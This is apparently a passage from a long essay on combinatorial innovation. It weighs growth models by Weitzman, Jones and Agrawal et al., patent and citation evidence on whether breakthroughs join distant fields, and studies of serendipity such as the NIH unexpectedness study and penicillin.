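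Unless pairs are scarce, these numbers don't show that narrow agents are hopeless or that large ones gain a lot from getting larger. Suppose every agent can pay for 40 tests a year and all pairs are equally promising. The agent with one field has 45 pairs, enough for the first year, so the agent with half of everything does no better that year. The narrow agent runs out in its second year unless its successes supply new pairs. In the long run of Weitzman's model, every agent has more pairs than it can pay to test, so the size of its stock of ideas makes no difference.

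Pairs are also very unlikely to be equally promising. When Romer presented his calculations at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof is supposed to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. Suppose 5 per cent of the pairs within fields work, but only 0.1 per cent of the pairs between fields. Then the 450 pairs within fields contain about 22 useful ideas, and the 4,500 between fields contain four or five. Swapping the two success rates would put nearly all the useful ideas between fields. The number of pairs is the same in both cases, so an agent can't use it to decide where to look.

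It is also odd to say that an agent "holds" an idea. Romer stressed that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea does not leave less of it for others. A glassmaker can read about metallurgy or hire somebody who understands it, as Arkwright hired clockmakers. The one-field agent with its 45 pairs is therefore a worst case, which applies fully only if other fields keep their ideas secret or the agent cannot learn them.

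### The best of many draws

In Weitzman's model, an idea is either useful or useless, and progress means having more useful ones. But people value the light bulb mainly because it gives better light than a candle, rather than because it adds a second source of light. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) therefore gives each combination, or recipe, a randomly drawn productivity. The economy uses only the best recipe, so growth depends on how fast the highest productivity found so far rises.

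If people have tried *K* recipes, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/*K*, however recipe quality is distributed. Jones compares this to temperatures in Palo Alto, where today has a one in *K* chance of being the hottest of *K* days if the climate has no trend. How much the record rises depends on the distribution's upper tail, which describes how quickly recipes become rarer as they get better.

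In a thin-tailed distribution, excellent recipes are extremely rare. Suppose that each extra unit of productivity halves the share of recipes that reach it. About one recipe in a thousand then reaches 10 units, one in a million reaches 20 and one in a billion reaches 30, so the best of a thousand draws will be around 10 and the best of a million around 20. Each thousandfold increase in the number of draws, *K*, adds about 10 units to the record, so the record rises with the logarithm of *K*. If *K* grew by a steady percentage each year, the record would rise by a fixed amount each year, and its percentage growth would keep falling.

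Combinations solve this problem because the number of possible recipes grows fast enough to offset exactly the growing difficulty of beating the record. With *N* ingredients, each of which a recipe can include or leave out, there are 2^*N* recipes. The logarithm of 2^*N* is proportional to *N*, so the record rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. If researchers increase the number of ingredients they have evaluated by 2 per cent a year, the best recipe also improves by 2 per cent a year. In Jones's full model, the number of ingredients grows because the number of researchers does, so long-run growth depends on population.

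The result depends on how thick the distribution's tail is. With a normal distribution, the record rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws, and productivity grows half as fast as the number of ingredients. If productivity is lognormally distributed, meaning its logarithm is normal, the tail is thicker and growth accelerates without end. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, has such a thin tail that even a combinatorial number of draws adds only a fixed amount to productivity each year. Nobody has observed the tail for inventions. Samuel Kortum's earlier model (1997) got steady growth without combinations by assuming a Pareto distribution, whose tail is much thicker than the normal one.

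Jones's model gives a second reason to distrust counts. An agent with 50 of 100 ingredients can make only about one in a quadrillion of the possible recipes. But its best recipe will be about half as good as the best overall if the share of recipes that reach a given productivity halves with each extra unit, about 70 per cent as good if productivity follows a normal distribution, and only about 3 per cent as good if it follows a standard lognormal distribution. So how far an agent with half the world's ideas would be behind the whole world depends almost entirely on the upper tail of the productivity distribution, which no one has measured.

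The tail also determines whether the model allows macroinventions. With Kortum's thick tail, a new record beats the old one by a sizeable percentage on average. With an exponential tail, as in the example, the gap between the best recipe and the second best stays about the same size while both improve, so it shrinks as a percentage. Each new idea then adds a smaller percentage improvement, and it takes ever more of them to keep growth steady. This is close to Hanson's picture of innovation as many small improvements. It would also make it hard for anyone to get far ahead by owning the best recipe.

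Jones tests the two versions on American patents. If every new idea improved on the last by a constant percentage, a constant number of new ideas each year would keep growth steady. Kortum had pointed out that US inventors received roughly 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. But by 2019 the Patent Office was granting 390,000 a year, 186,000 of them to US inventors. Jones calculates that if ideas were as large as Kortum assumed, the rise in patents would have made the economy grow eight times as fast. Changes in the law could explain part of the rise, but patents also increased in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before the surge that Jones links to those changes. A separate count of "breakthrough" patents, based on their wording, rose more than twentyfold over the century.

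This is reasonable evidence that the typical patent contributes less than it used to, but weaker evidence about rare large inventions, which would hardly show up in an annual total. The thin-tailed model also predicts that if the best recipe's percentage lead keeps shrinking, the profit margins of the firms that own the best recipes should shrink towards zero, and so should the reward for inventing. Jones calls this an opportunity more than a shortcoming, since economists would need a new explanation for the differences between firms.

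Jones and Weitzman also disagree about the cost of evaluating recipes. In the halving example, raising the record from 20 to 21 takes about a million more draws, and raising it from 30 to 31 takes about a billion. The number of recipes in Jones's model grows faster than research budgets, which grow exponentially at best. If each recipe cost even a little to evaluate, progress would slow.

His answer is that people discard combinations like chicken ice cream without testing them. Chess grandmasters also face an enormous number of possible moves, and they often find the move that a computer chooses after searching billions of positions. He also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that sterile combinations never even enter an inventor's mind. The number of record-breaking ideas grows only as fast as the number of researchers, so in the simplest version of the model each researcher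 has a constant number of good ideas to work on. The comparison with chess is encouraging but proves little, because a chess player finds out within hours whether a move was good, while a chemist may wait years to find out whether an idea was.

### Predicting which combinations will work

In their 2019 model, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl treat researchers' ability to search through combinations of ideas as a quantity that AI could change. A researcher who can draw on *a* ideas faces *Z* = 2^*a* possible combinations. The number of discoveries is proportional to (*Z*^θ − 1)/θ, where θ measures how well researchers can search. When *Z* is large, a 1 per cent increase in possible combinations produces about θ per cent more discoveries. If θ falls to zero, the formula becomes the logarithm of *Z*, and discoveries rise only in proportion to *a*.

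A researcher with 20 ideas can combine them in about a million ways. The formula gives 14 discoveries if θ is zero and 30 if θ is 0.1 (the units are arbitrary). With 40 ideas, there are about a trillion combinations, and the formula gives 28 and 150 discoveries. So doubling the number of ideas doubles the output of a researcher who searches badly (θ = 0) and multiplies by five the output of one who searches slightly better (θ = 0.1).

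An AI that predicts which combinations will work raises θ. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of Atomwise, a company whose software predicts which molecules might make useful drugs. They distinguish it from AI that finds relevant papers, which increases *a*, the number of ideas within a researcher's reach. Better access raises the growth rate permanently, while better prediction raises it only temporarily, because in the model θ falls back to zero as knowledge accumulates and the combinations become too numerous for any method of search.

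They assume that last condition rather than derive it. If θ stayed even slightly above zero, the growth rate would eventually rise without limit, which they rule out because no reasonable growth model could accommodate it. They expect θ to fall because the search is so large. Just 266 ideas give about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, and the US Patent Office sorts technologies into more than 150,000 subclasses. But these figures again only count possibilities, and a good predictor doesn't look at every combination, just as a grandmaster doesn't look at every line of play. The argument needs evidence that predictions get worse as knowledge grows, not just that there are more possibilities.

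The same model may provide the best theoretical argument for a single large agent. When θ is positive, a merged team discovers more than its parts would separately, whereas when θ is zero it discovers the same things. In the example, two researchers who each have 20 different ideas make 60 discoveries in total, while one team with all 40 ideas makes 150. Better prediction therefore makes pooling knowledge more valuable. This holds if the two sets of ideas don't overlap and the merged team can use all of them. The second condition is hard for people in a large organisation to meet, but perhaps easier for a single AI system.

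Weitzman's model suggests a more lasting benefit from prediction. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, models AI as a way of ranking combinations so that expensive tests go first to those most likely to work. Suppose a laboratory can afford 100 tests and faces 4,950 pairs, about 50 of which work. Random testing should find about one. If a predictor puts 20 of the good pairs among its top 100, the laboratory finds 20 for the same money. In Weitzman's model, this raises π′(0), the chance of success per dollar, which helps determine long-run growth. If capital has a weight of one third in production, and the shares of income saved and spent on research stay fixed, doubling π′(0) raises the growth rate by about 59 per cent for as long as the improvement lasts. The two models differ on whether the improvement would last, and neither provides evidence.

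Prediction may also work best close to what people already know. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that drug-discovery models search for candidates that resemble successful drugs, and so steer different laboratories towards the same biological pathways. He thinks AI could also make ideas easier to carry between fields, if people choose actively among its suggestions. The argument is conceptual and has no data, but it identifies a real gap in the growth models, where a higher θ improves the search everywhere at once.

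Other parts of research can hold growth back even if prediction becomes excellent. In *AI in Science* (2026), Agrawal and colleagues multiply together productivity at four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They expect AI to help more at some stages than at others, and they assume that some will still need human judgment. According to *Superhuman science*, by the same three economists, better prediction can either increase or reduce the demand for tests, depending on the kind of innovation.

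Multiplying the stages is a fairly mild way to represent a bottleneck, since a tenfold gain at one stage still makes the whole process ten times as productive. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones proposed a stricter version, in which every task is essential and the slowest ones limit overall progress. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* illustrates this with a world in which each step of progress takes twice as much inventors' work as the last. If the number of inventors doubles every century, the world advances one step a century. If machines also take over 2.3 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, the people they replace move to the tasks that are left. Together with population growth, this increases the labour on each remaining task by 3 per cent a year. That labour doubles about every 23 years, and the world advances one step each time it does. Progress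 is faster than before but never accelerates, even when machines do 99 per cent of the tasks.

If machines do every task, growth can accelerate. Suppose each step lets the economy build ten times as many machines, while the next step needs only twice as much work. That next step then takes a fifth of the time. Growth could also accelerate before full automation if machines could make up for the tasks they cannot do, for example by analysing data so well that a discovery needs fewer experiments. For an agent hoping to outgrow everyone else, automating the last few essential tasks could matter more than how many ideas it has.

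### Near and distant combinations

None of these models shows that distant combinations are better than near ones. In Weitzman's, every pair has the same chance of success for the same money. Jones draws each recipe's productivity independently from one distribution, so a recipe that mixes chemistry with music has the same prospects as one that stays within chemistry. He mentions that recipes with many ingredients in common might have similar productivities, but leaves this for future research. If they do, near combinations have an advantage, because a variation on a successful recipe would be a better bet than a random draw. Distant combinations would also have one, because a thousand similar recipes would amount to fewer than a thousand independent draws.

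The 2019 paper by Agrawal and colleagues comes closest to including distance. They describe combinations as points on a landscape, where a purely local search changes one ingredient of a known success at a time. The number of combinations an inventor can try this way rises only in proportion to the number of ideas available, which matches a θ of zero. A positive θ means searching more of the landscape. The benefit comes from trying more combinations, and the model doesn't make distant parts of the landscape richer than nearby ones.

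The mathematics therefore doesn't support the view that macroinventions come from joining unrelated fields. Reassigning the 100 ideas to ten different fields at random would not change any result. The models are also compatible with the opposite view. *The double-edged sword of recombination*, a study of patents, raises the possibility that inventors have to search narrowly within one domain to find the openings for a breakthrough.

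## Do breakthroughs join distant fields? Evidence from patents and papers

Inventors who apply for a patent have to name the earlier patents they build on, and scientists list the papers they drew on. Researchers can use these lists to check whether the most important inventions and discoveries joined distant fields, a question the growth models leave open. To do this, they have to measure both how far apart the sources were and how much the result mattered. Studies that measure importance by citations mostly find that more important work drew on more distant sources, but studies that look for new topics or the replacement of old ideas mostly don't find this.

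### Measuring distance

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked at which journals scientists cite together. They counted how often each pair of journals appeared in the same reference list and compared this with chance. To find the chance level, a computer shuffled citations among papers at random, leaving every paper with as many references and citations as before. The score for a pair is

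*z* = (observed count − expected count) / σ

where the expected count is the average over the shuffles, and σ, the standard deviation, is how much the count typically varies from one shuffle to the next. If scientists cite two journals together 20 times in a year, and the shuffles give 50 on average with a σ of 10, then *z* is −3. A pair with a negative score is atypical. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

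A paper with many references has many pairs, and their scores can be summarised in different ways. Suppose a paper has 20 pairs, of which 17 score 60 and three score −15. The median is 60, so the paper is mostly conventional. The 10th percentile, the score a tenth of the way up from the rarest pair, is −15, so the paper also contains some unusual combinations. If all 20 pairs scored −15, the 10th percentile would still be −15, but the median would fall to −15. Later studies disagree partly because they use different summaries.

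Pairings of journals from different disciplines are not necessarily unusual. In the 1990s, only 40 per cent of them had a negative score. Reference lists show how authors presented an idea, which may not be how they found it. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in working them out.

### Distance and citations

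Among patents, distant combinations seem risky. In *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, Fleming (2001) measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it. He found that inventions with unfamiliar components and combinations were less useful on average but varied more in usefulness, with more scope for both failures and breakthroughs.

Inventions with a lower average value can still include more of the very best ones if their values vary more. Suppose the value of inventions follows a normal distribution, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 for near combinations, and an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 6 for distant ones. About one near combination in 2,300 will then be worth more than 20, compared with one distant combination in 44. An inventor who can afford only one attempt does better on average with a near combination, but a funder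 who can pay for thousands and keep the best does better with distant ones, which if anything favours large agents.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, describe Fleming's study of 17,264 US patents as showing that wider recombination increased citations, but Fleming reported fewer citations on average. They also object to treating greater variability as evidence of innovation, since outcomes with a higher average usually vary more. This objection may apply to some later studies, but a higher average cannot explain Fleming's result, because the average fell while the spread grew.

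Among papers, the evidence favours distance more clearly. Uzzi and colleagues studied 17.9 million of them and called a paper a hit if it was among the 5 per cent with the most citations after eight years. They divided papers by whether their median score was in the upper or lower half of all papers, and by whether their 10th percentile was below zero. For papers from 1990 to 2000, the number of hits per 100 papers was:

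| | Some unusual pairs | Few or no unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional median | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional median | 5.33 | 2.05 |

Papers that added a few unusual combinations to many familiar ones were the most likely to be hits. Unusual pairs added about 3.3 hits per 100 papers and a conventional median added about 3.8, each regardless of the other, so familiarity helped at least as much as novelty. Only 6.7 per cent of papers had both features. The sizes of the four groups imply that papers with few or no unusual pairs produced about three-fifths of the hits.

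Unusual pairs may not have caused the extra citations. About 50 per cent of papers by three or more authors included them, compared with 36 per cent of papers by one author, and larger teams also get more citations. Uzzi and colleagues found an advantage for unusual pairs at every team size they examined, so team size alone does not explain it. But they could not rule out that better scientists are more willing to look outside their field.

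Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, used tens of millions of papers and patents to build a model that predicts which keywords and cited journals will occur together. They counted a combination as surprising if the model gave it a low probability. Work with surprising combinations was more likely to be in the top 10 per cent for citations. It tended to come from outsiders trained in distant disciplines, whereas outsiders had no significant advantage in producing the English macroinventions.

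Joining distant fields may require experts from each. Petersen, Ahmed and Pavlidis (2021), in *Grand challenges and emergent modes of convergence science*, studied 655,386 publications by brain scientists. Papers that combined several subjects and had authors from several disciplines received 16 per cent more citations than papers confined to one. Teams that took on distant subjects without recruiting anyone from those disciplines did markedly worse, although this approach was becoming more common. A large organisation that wants to combine distant fields can hire the experts it may need.

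Not all the citation studies agree. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* presents evidence that research combining distant fields has more impact. But it also describes a study of Dutch physics by Rinia, van Leeuwen and van Raan, in which interdisciplinary programmes had less impact than those at the core of physics. The gap narrowed when they used relative measures of impact.

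These studies also leave out work that nobody published or patented. Li and colleagues cite Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, who studied 6.4 million biomedical abstracts and found that research on new chemicals was harder to publish than research on familiar ones but earned more citations. If reviewers reject weak unusual papers but accept equally weak conventional ones, the published papers will make unusual research look better than it is.

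### New topics and Nobel prizes

Citations indicate how many people found a work useful, but usefulness is only part of what makes a macroinvention. A better version of a popular laboratory technique can attract thousands of citations without being radically new. In *The double-edged sword of recombination*, Kaplan and Vakili (2015) therefore looked for novelty in the text of patents. They used a topic model, which finds subjects in documents from words that tend to occur together, to identify nanotechnology patents that started a new topic.

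Those patents were more likely to come from searching within one domain than from combining distant ones, probably because people have to know a subject well to notice where its accepted ideas fail. Broad combinations did contribute to economic value, which Kaplan and Vakili measured by citations. Combining distant domains could therefore make an invention more valuable without making it more original.

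Starting a new topic is closer to Mokyr's definition of a macroinvention than being highly cited is, so this result is strong evidence against the claim that macroinventions come from distant fields. But it covers only 2,384 patents in one area. Nanotechnology grew out of physics, chemistry and engineering, so a search that counts as local there might have counted as distant a generation earlier. A patent can also use new vocabulary for an old idea.

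In 2020 Fontana and colleagues used a different test of importance, whether a paper was a recognised breakthrough, such as Nobel Prize-winning work. They compared this with measures of novelty in 230,000 physics papers published between 1985 and 2005. Li and colleagues report that atypical journal pairs and first-time combinations of knowledge were both strongly associated with interdisciplinary work but not with the breakthroughs. Nobel-winning papers are very rare, and a physics prize may favour work at the centre of physics. Even so, if breakthroughs usually came from joining distant fields, one would expect them to be associated with these measures.

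### Replacing earlier work

The disruption index measures whether later authors stop citing the work that an invention or discovery built on. Funk and Owen-Smith (2012), in *A Dynamic Network Approach to Breakthrough Innovation*, devised it for patents, because citation counts don't distinguish inventions that reinforce existing technology from those that replace it. For any paper or patent, the index is

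*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

where *N*ᵢ is the number of later works that cite it but none of its references, *N*ⱼ is the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ is the number that cite only its references. Suppose six later papers cite a new method alone, two cite it together with the method it builds on, and two cite only the old method. Then *D* is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. The maximum is 1, for a work that later authors always cite alone, and the minimum is −1.

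Funk and Owen-Smith found that citations to earlier patents fell by 60 per cent after a highly disruptive patent built on them. This supports their interpretation of the index, but less than it seems to, because some of the fall is built into the index's definition. A patent can score highly only if few later patents cite its predecessors.

Li and colleagues calculated both measures for about 41 million papers. They took the 10th percentile of each paper's journal scores and reversed its sign, so that a higher number means a more atypical paper. More atypical papers were less disruptive on average, in every broad field, period and team size. They concluded that scientists who combine distant fields usually do so by applying an established idea to a new subject, whereas breakthroughs replace an established idea within its own subject.

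The main example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundations of computer science. Turing started from Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof and recast the problem in terms of a simple imaginary machine. The paper's disruption score of 0.71 puts it in the top 1 per cent, but its seven references are thoroughly conventional, all of them standard works of mathematics and logic.

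The way the index is calculated may explain part of the negative correlation. Li and colleagues show that a paper's score depends mainly on how its citation count compares with that of its most-cited reference. Suppose a paper has 100 citations, 80 of them from papers that don't cite any of its references. If its most-cited reference has 100 citations, *D* is about 0.3. If that reference has 9,900 citations, *D* is about 0.006, even though later papers cite the paper in the same way. A paper that brings a famous idea into a new field will therefore score close to zero even if its result is important.

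*Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), a follow-up published in December, compares two papers to check a measure of topic similarity, and the comparison unintentionally illustrates the problem. A 1972 paper that improved the conditions for a two-year-old method of identifying the chemicals in lichens has a disruption score of 0.31, in the top 1 per cent. A 2019 study of bird migration, whose most-cited reference is a famous statistics paper, scores 0.000051. The lichen paper did replace its predecessor, but in Mokyr's terms it looks like a microinvention.

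However, famous references can only pull a score towards zero, and in the follow-up the most atypical papers often scored below zero. The length of the reference list could explain these negative scores. Li and colleagues held the authors and topic constant by comparing versions of the same paper, usually a preprint and a journal article. Papers that became more atypical from one version to the next also became less disruptive. A 10-point rise in atypicality went with a fall of 0.009 in disruption, which is small but not negligible when a score of 0.02 is enough for the top 5 per cent.

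But authors often add references when they revise. One paper on stock prices went from 18 references to 33. Suppose each later paper that cites it has a 5 per cent chance of citing each reference. About 40 per cent of those later papers would cite none of the references if there were 18, but only 18 per cent would if there were 33. The disruption score would fall sharply even if the added references didn't change the paper's ideas.

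The December paper repeats the comparison on 2,461 pairs of versions and finds the same slope. The correlation also remains negative among papers with similar numbers of citations, and when distance is based on the subjects of the references instead of their journals. Neither check removes the effect of longer reference lists. The subject-based measure takes the greatest distance between any two subjects in the list, which adding references can increase but never reduce.

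Li and colleagues also report that 52 per cent of highly disruptive, highly cited papers share a field with their most-cited reference, against 1.4 per cent if fields were assigned at random. The random baseline is a poor comparison because scientists in general mostly cite their own field. A more informative regression in the follow-up shows that, among disruptive papers, those with higher disruption scores were closer in topic to their most-cited reference, even after adjusting for field, date, citations and team size.

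The follow-up also examines famous breakthroughs, some nominated by 20 scientists and others chosen by the editors of *Nature*. All of them have positive disruption scores, and Li and colleagues conclude that disruption identifies breakthroughs better than atypicality does. But the researchers asked the scientists to name papers that departed from earlier work, so we would expect those papers to have high disruption scores.

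The same lists contain more evidence for distant combinations than Li and colleagues suggest. Of the 17 papers with an atypicality score, eight (47 per cent) score above zero. By Uzzi's count, about 41 per cent of all papers did so in the 1980s, a rough comparison, since 12 of the 17 appeared before 1990. The breakthroughs were therefore at least as atypical as ordinary papers. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz's 1998 paper on small-world networks and a 1992 paper on porous materials both score above 43, the threshold for the most atypical 1 per cent. If breakthroughs were no more atypical than other papers, a set of 17 would include two or more papers above that threshold about one time in 80. Seventeen papers are too few to settle the matter, but they don't support the idea that breakthroughs avoid distant fields.

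### Why an earlier study found the opposite

*New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (Lin, Evans and Wu, 2021), which shares two of its three authors with the 2025 papers, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that highly atypical papers had a 61 per cent chance of being disruptive, against 36 per cent for conventional ones. Disruption peaked among papers whose median journal pair was atypical, which made up only 2.3 per cent of the total.

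Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of summary statistic. The earlier study mainly used the median, while they used the 10th percentile, as Uzzi and colleagues had done to measure novelty. A paper with a few unusual references in an otherwise conventional list is atypical by the 10th percentile but not by the median. It belongs to an established literature, which later authors will probably cite along with it. When nearly all of a paper's reference pairs are unusual, later authors may have no established literature to cite with it and so cite it alone.

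This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Lin and colleagues also compared the most and least disruptive papers from 1970 by their 10th percentiles, and the disruptive ones were again more atypical, although the difference was smaller than for the median. The two studies also used different databases, and the earlier one concentrated on papers from four years between 1970 and 2000. Nobody has shown how much each difference contributes.

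The earlier relationship was weak in any case. The correlation between a paper's disruption and its median score was −0.05, so the median score explains about 0.25 per cent of the variation in disruption. The relationship was stronger in computer science and engineering than in biology, chemistry and physics.

Both sides use James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA as an example. One side used it in 2021 to show that disruptive work draws on scattered sources, because it cited journals as far apart as the *Journal of Geophysical Research* and the *Journal of Chemical Physics*. The other used it in 2025 to show replacement within a single topic, because it displaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's incorrect model of DNA. Both descriptions are accurate, since Watson and Crick used evidence from several fields to solve a problem within one field.

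### Does disruption measure importance?

In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) doubt that the index measures innovation at all. They point out that a paper can score 0.33 with only three relevant later papers, if two cite it but not its references and one cites both. They also reanalysed the data behind a 2026 article in *Science* on ageing scientists. The countries with the largest share of papers scoring above zero were Iraq, at 57.5 per cent, and Nigeria, at 56 per cent. China's share was 26.9 per cent. They suggest that the index reflects differences in referencing habits, such as citing local work instead of internationally known papers.

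This is a strong objection to comparing countries and to counting every paper that scores above zero as disruptive. It is weaker against using very high scores for highly cited papers, because a handful of later citations cannot determine the result. The scientists Li and colleagues surveyed also mostly agreed with the index, and they did not know how it would be used.

Changes over time are open to similar doubts. In the December paper, the share of papers with positive disruption scores falls from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020, while the share of atypical papers rises from nearly 20 per cent to over 50 per cent. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that scientists now extend old ideas more often than they overturn them. But *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a continuing dispute about the fall in disruption. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli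 attribute the fall to a bias from the growing number of citations, and in an exchange in *Nature* in August 2026, part of it was attributed to faults in the data.

The correlation between novelty and disruption can change sign depending on how novelty is measured. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) reports correlations close to zero for its standardised scores, which adjust for what would be expected by chance. But one raw score, which reflects new combinations of existing topics, has a positive correlation of 0.399 with disruption. The negative correlation in the 41 million papers therefore depends on the measures used and is not a general law of discovery.

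### What the second step can claim

None of these measures quite captures what Mokyr meant by a macroinvention. Newcomen's engine joined the physics of air to the drainage of mines, but it didn't make the physics obsolete. If citation records had existed in 1712, later engineers might well have cited Newcomen and the physicists together, giving one of the clearest macroinventions a low disruption score. Atypicality can fail in the opposite direction, because an invention can combine distant fields without being a macroinvention. Funk and Owen-Smith describe one example, the Reebok Pump, which engineers created by combining an athletic shoe with inflatable splints and the technology of intravenous drip bags.

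If macroinventions come from joining unrelated fields, as the second step of the argument claims, the most important works should draw on unusual combinations more often than the rest. The claim narrowly passes this test when importance is measured by citations. In the 1990s data from Uzzi and colleagues, about three in ten papers contained unusual pairs, and these papers made up nearly four in ten of the most highly cited. The claim fails when importance is measured by new topics in nanotechnology or by Nobel-winning physics. The disruption studies also provide some evidence against it, but their results depend too much on how many works are cited, and how famous those works are, to settle the question.

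For the second step, the evidence shows at most that some major advances join distant fields, and that a few unusual combinations improve the odds when the people making them also know one field very well. This is too weak to support the case against a single agent. An agent confined to one field would miss some opportunities, but it could still do the kind of work that produced most of the hits and perhaps most of the new topics.

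## Accident and simultaneous discovery

Mokyr thought macroinventions were mostly lucky finds. If he was right, how long a rich agent would have to wait for the next one depends on what people mean by luck, and on whether someone else would soon have made the same discovery without the accident.

### What counts as serendipity

The English writer Horace Walpole coined "serendipity" in a letter of 1754. He took it from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who through "accidents and sagacity" kept finding things they had not been looking for. Heinze (2005) quotes the letter in a review of *The Travels and Adventures of Serendipity*, a history of the word by the sociologist Robert K. Merton and the historian Elinor Barber. Walpole's example involves more sagacity than accident, since one of the princes worked out that a mule blind in its right eye had recently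 come along the same road because the grass was gone only on the left.

Walpole seems to have used the word "serendipity" only once, according to The Skeptic's *The Travels and Adventures of Serendipity*, another review of the book. Deflem (2005), in *Book review*, adds that Merton found the word by accident while looking up a different one in the dictionary.

Merton considered Walpole's definition too strict for science, because it excludes every discovery that somebody was looking for. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, built a wider typology from 118 examples, many of them from Merton's notes and clippings. He classified them by whether the researcher was trying to solve a particular problem and by what the finding solved. He named his four types after Walpole, Merton, the economist Paula Stephan and Vannevar Bush, who argued in 1945 that the US government should not plan science too closely.

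| Type | The search | What the finding solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Aimed at a problem | A different problem | Pfizer was testing a drug for angina when the trials showed that it treated erectile dysfunction. The drug became Viagra. |
| Mertonian | Aimed at a problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear had spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. |
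| Bushian | Not aimed at a problem | A problem people already had | In 1844 Horace Wells saw a man on laughing gas injure his leg and feel no pain. Wells then used the gas as an anaesthetic. |
| Stephanian | Not aimed at a problem | A problem that came up later | In 1903 Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask, and a dried film inside held the pieces together. He later heard about injuries from car windows and made safety glass. |

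How an accident is classified depends on how far back the account goes. Goodyear's accident at the stove looks Bushian if the account starts that day and Mertonian if it starts ten years earlier. Merton suspected that many such anecdotes were exaggerated or apocryphal, and he often failed to confirm them.

People also use the word "serendipity" loosely. They have applied it to Salvarsan, an early syphilis drug, although Paul Ehrlich found it by testing 605 other preparations first. By that standard, Edison's light-bulb filament was serendipitous too. Nobody could have known which material would work, but anyone who could afford thousands of tests had a good chance of finding one.

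In Yaqub's typology, Walpolian and Mertonian accidents happen to people who are already looking for something specific. A funder who supports a directed search therefore also funds the accidental discoveries that come from it. This undermines the argument against directing research made by scientists who want funders to leave them alone, who often cite lucky discoveries.

It is less certain that the funder can use these accidental discoveries. Yaqub points out that a result may be so far from what a company expected that only a rival can make sense of it. Pfizer could sell Viagra because it already sold drugs. A company that made only heart monitors would presumably have had to license the discovery or ignore it, so an agent that works in many fields should waste fewer of its accidental discoveries.

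Good management can also prevent useful accidents. The biologist Salvador Luria recommended slightly untidy experiments, as long as the experimenter knows where the untidiness is. Many scientists had measured how well bacteria survive ultraviolet light, carefully keeping the other lighting the same each time. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco, who were sloppier, put their plates only sometimes near the window, and so discovered that daylight changes the survival rate.

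### How often funded research goes off target

A collection of lucky discoveries cannot show how common such discoveries are, because it leaves out the ordinary ones. Sampat and Yaqub therefore proposed treating serendipity as a hypothesis to test. They later joined two colleagues in a large study of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

Since 2008 the NIH has labelled its grants with categories such as diseases and research areas, but it doesn't label the papers that result. Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, trained a program on grant abstracts and their labels, then used it to label the papers. They compared 90,962 grants with the resulting papers, which made about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs. They called a category "unexpected" if the paper had it but the grant didn't.

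In 70 per cent of the pairs, the paper had at least one unexpected category. Some categories are nearly synonyms, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", and merging similar ones reduced the figure to 58 per cent. Most research still stayed roughly within the areas the NIH had funded, as only 13 per cent of papers had no category in common with their grant, or 11 per cent after merging.

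These figures probably overstate how often research produces surprises. The 1.25 million pairs contain only about 716,000 different papers because many papers acknowledged more than one grant. If a cancer grant and a diabetes grant both supported a paper on cancer in diabetics, "diabetes" would count as unexpected for the cancer grant even though the diabetes grant had paid for it. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may also have expected a category that is missing from their grant's labels. When research does change direction, luck is only one possible reason. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction*, based on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, also lists failure and curiosity.

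Two smaller results matter more for the argument about macroinventions. The NIH sometimes chooses a narrow topic and invites proposals on it. Papers from these grants were about three to five percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category than papers from other grants. The difference is small, and the study cannot show what caused it, but if directing research prevented surprises, these papers should have been less likely to have one. The results also hardly changed when Aslan and colleagues looked only at the most-cited 10, 5 or 1 per cent of papers. If the most important findings were especially accidental, the most-cited papers should have strayed further from their grants.

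### Penicillin

Penicillin is probably the most famous accidental discovery in medicine, and it depended on several accidents. Yaqub's account starts in the 1920s with Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London. Fleming had a runny nose, and a drop fell on a dish and dissolved some of the bacteria. This led him to lysozyme, a natural substance that kills some bacteria, and made him alert to anything similar.

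In September 1928 Fleming came back from holiday and found a mould on one of his dishes, with the bacteria around it dissolving. Penicillin works on bacteria while they are growing, so the mould must have started growing before the bacteria did, which probably required a spell of cool weather. Fleming published the finding in 1929.

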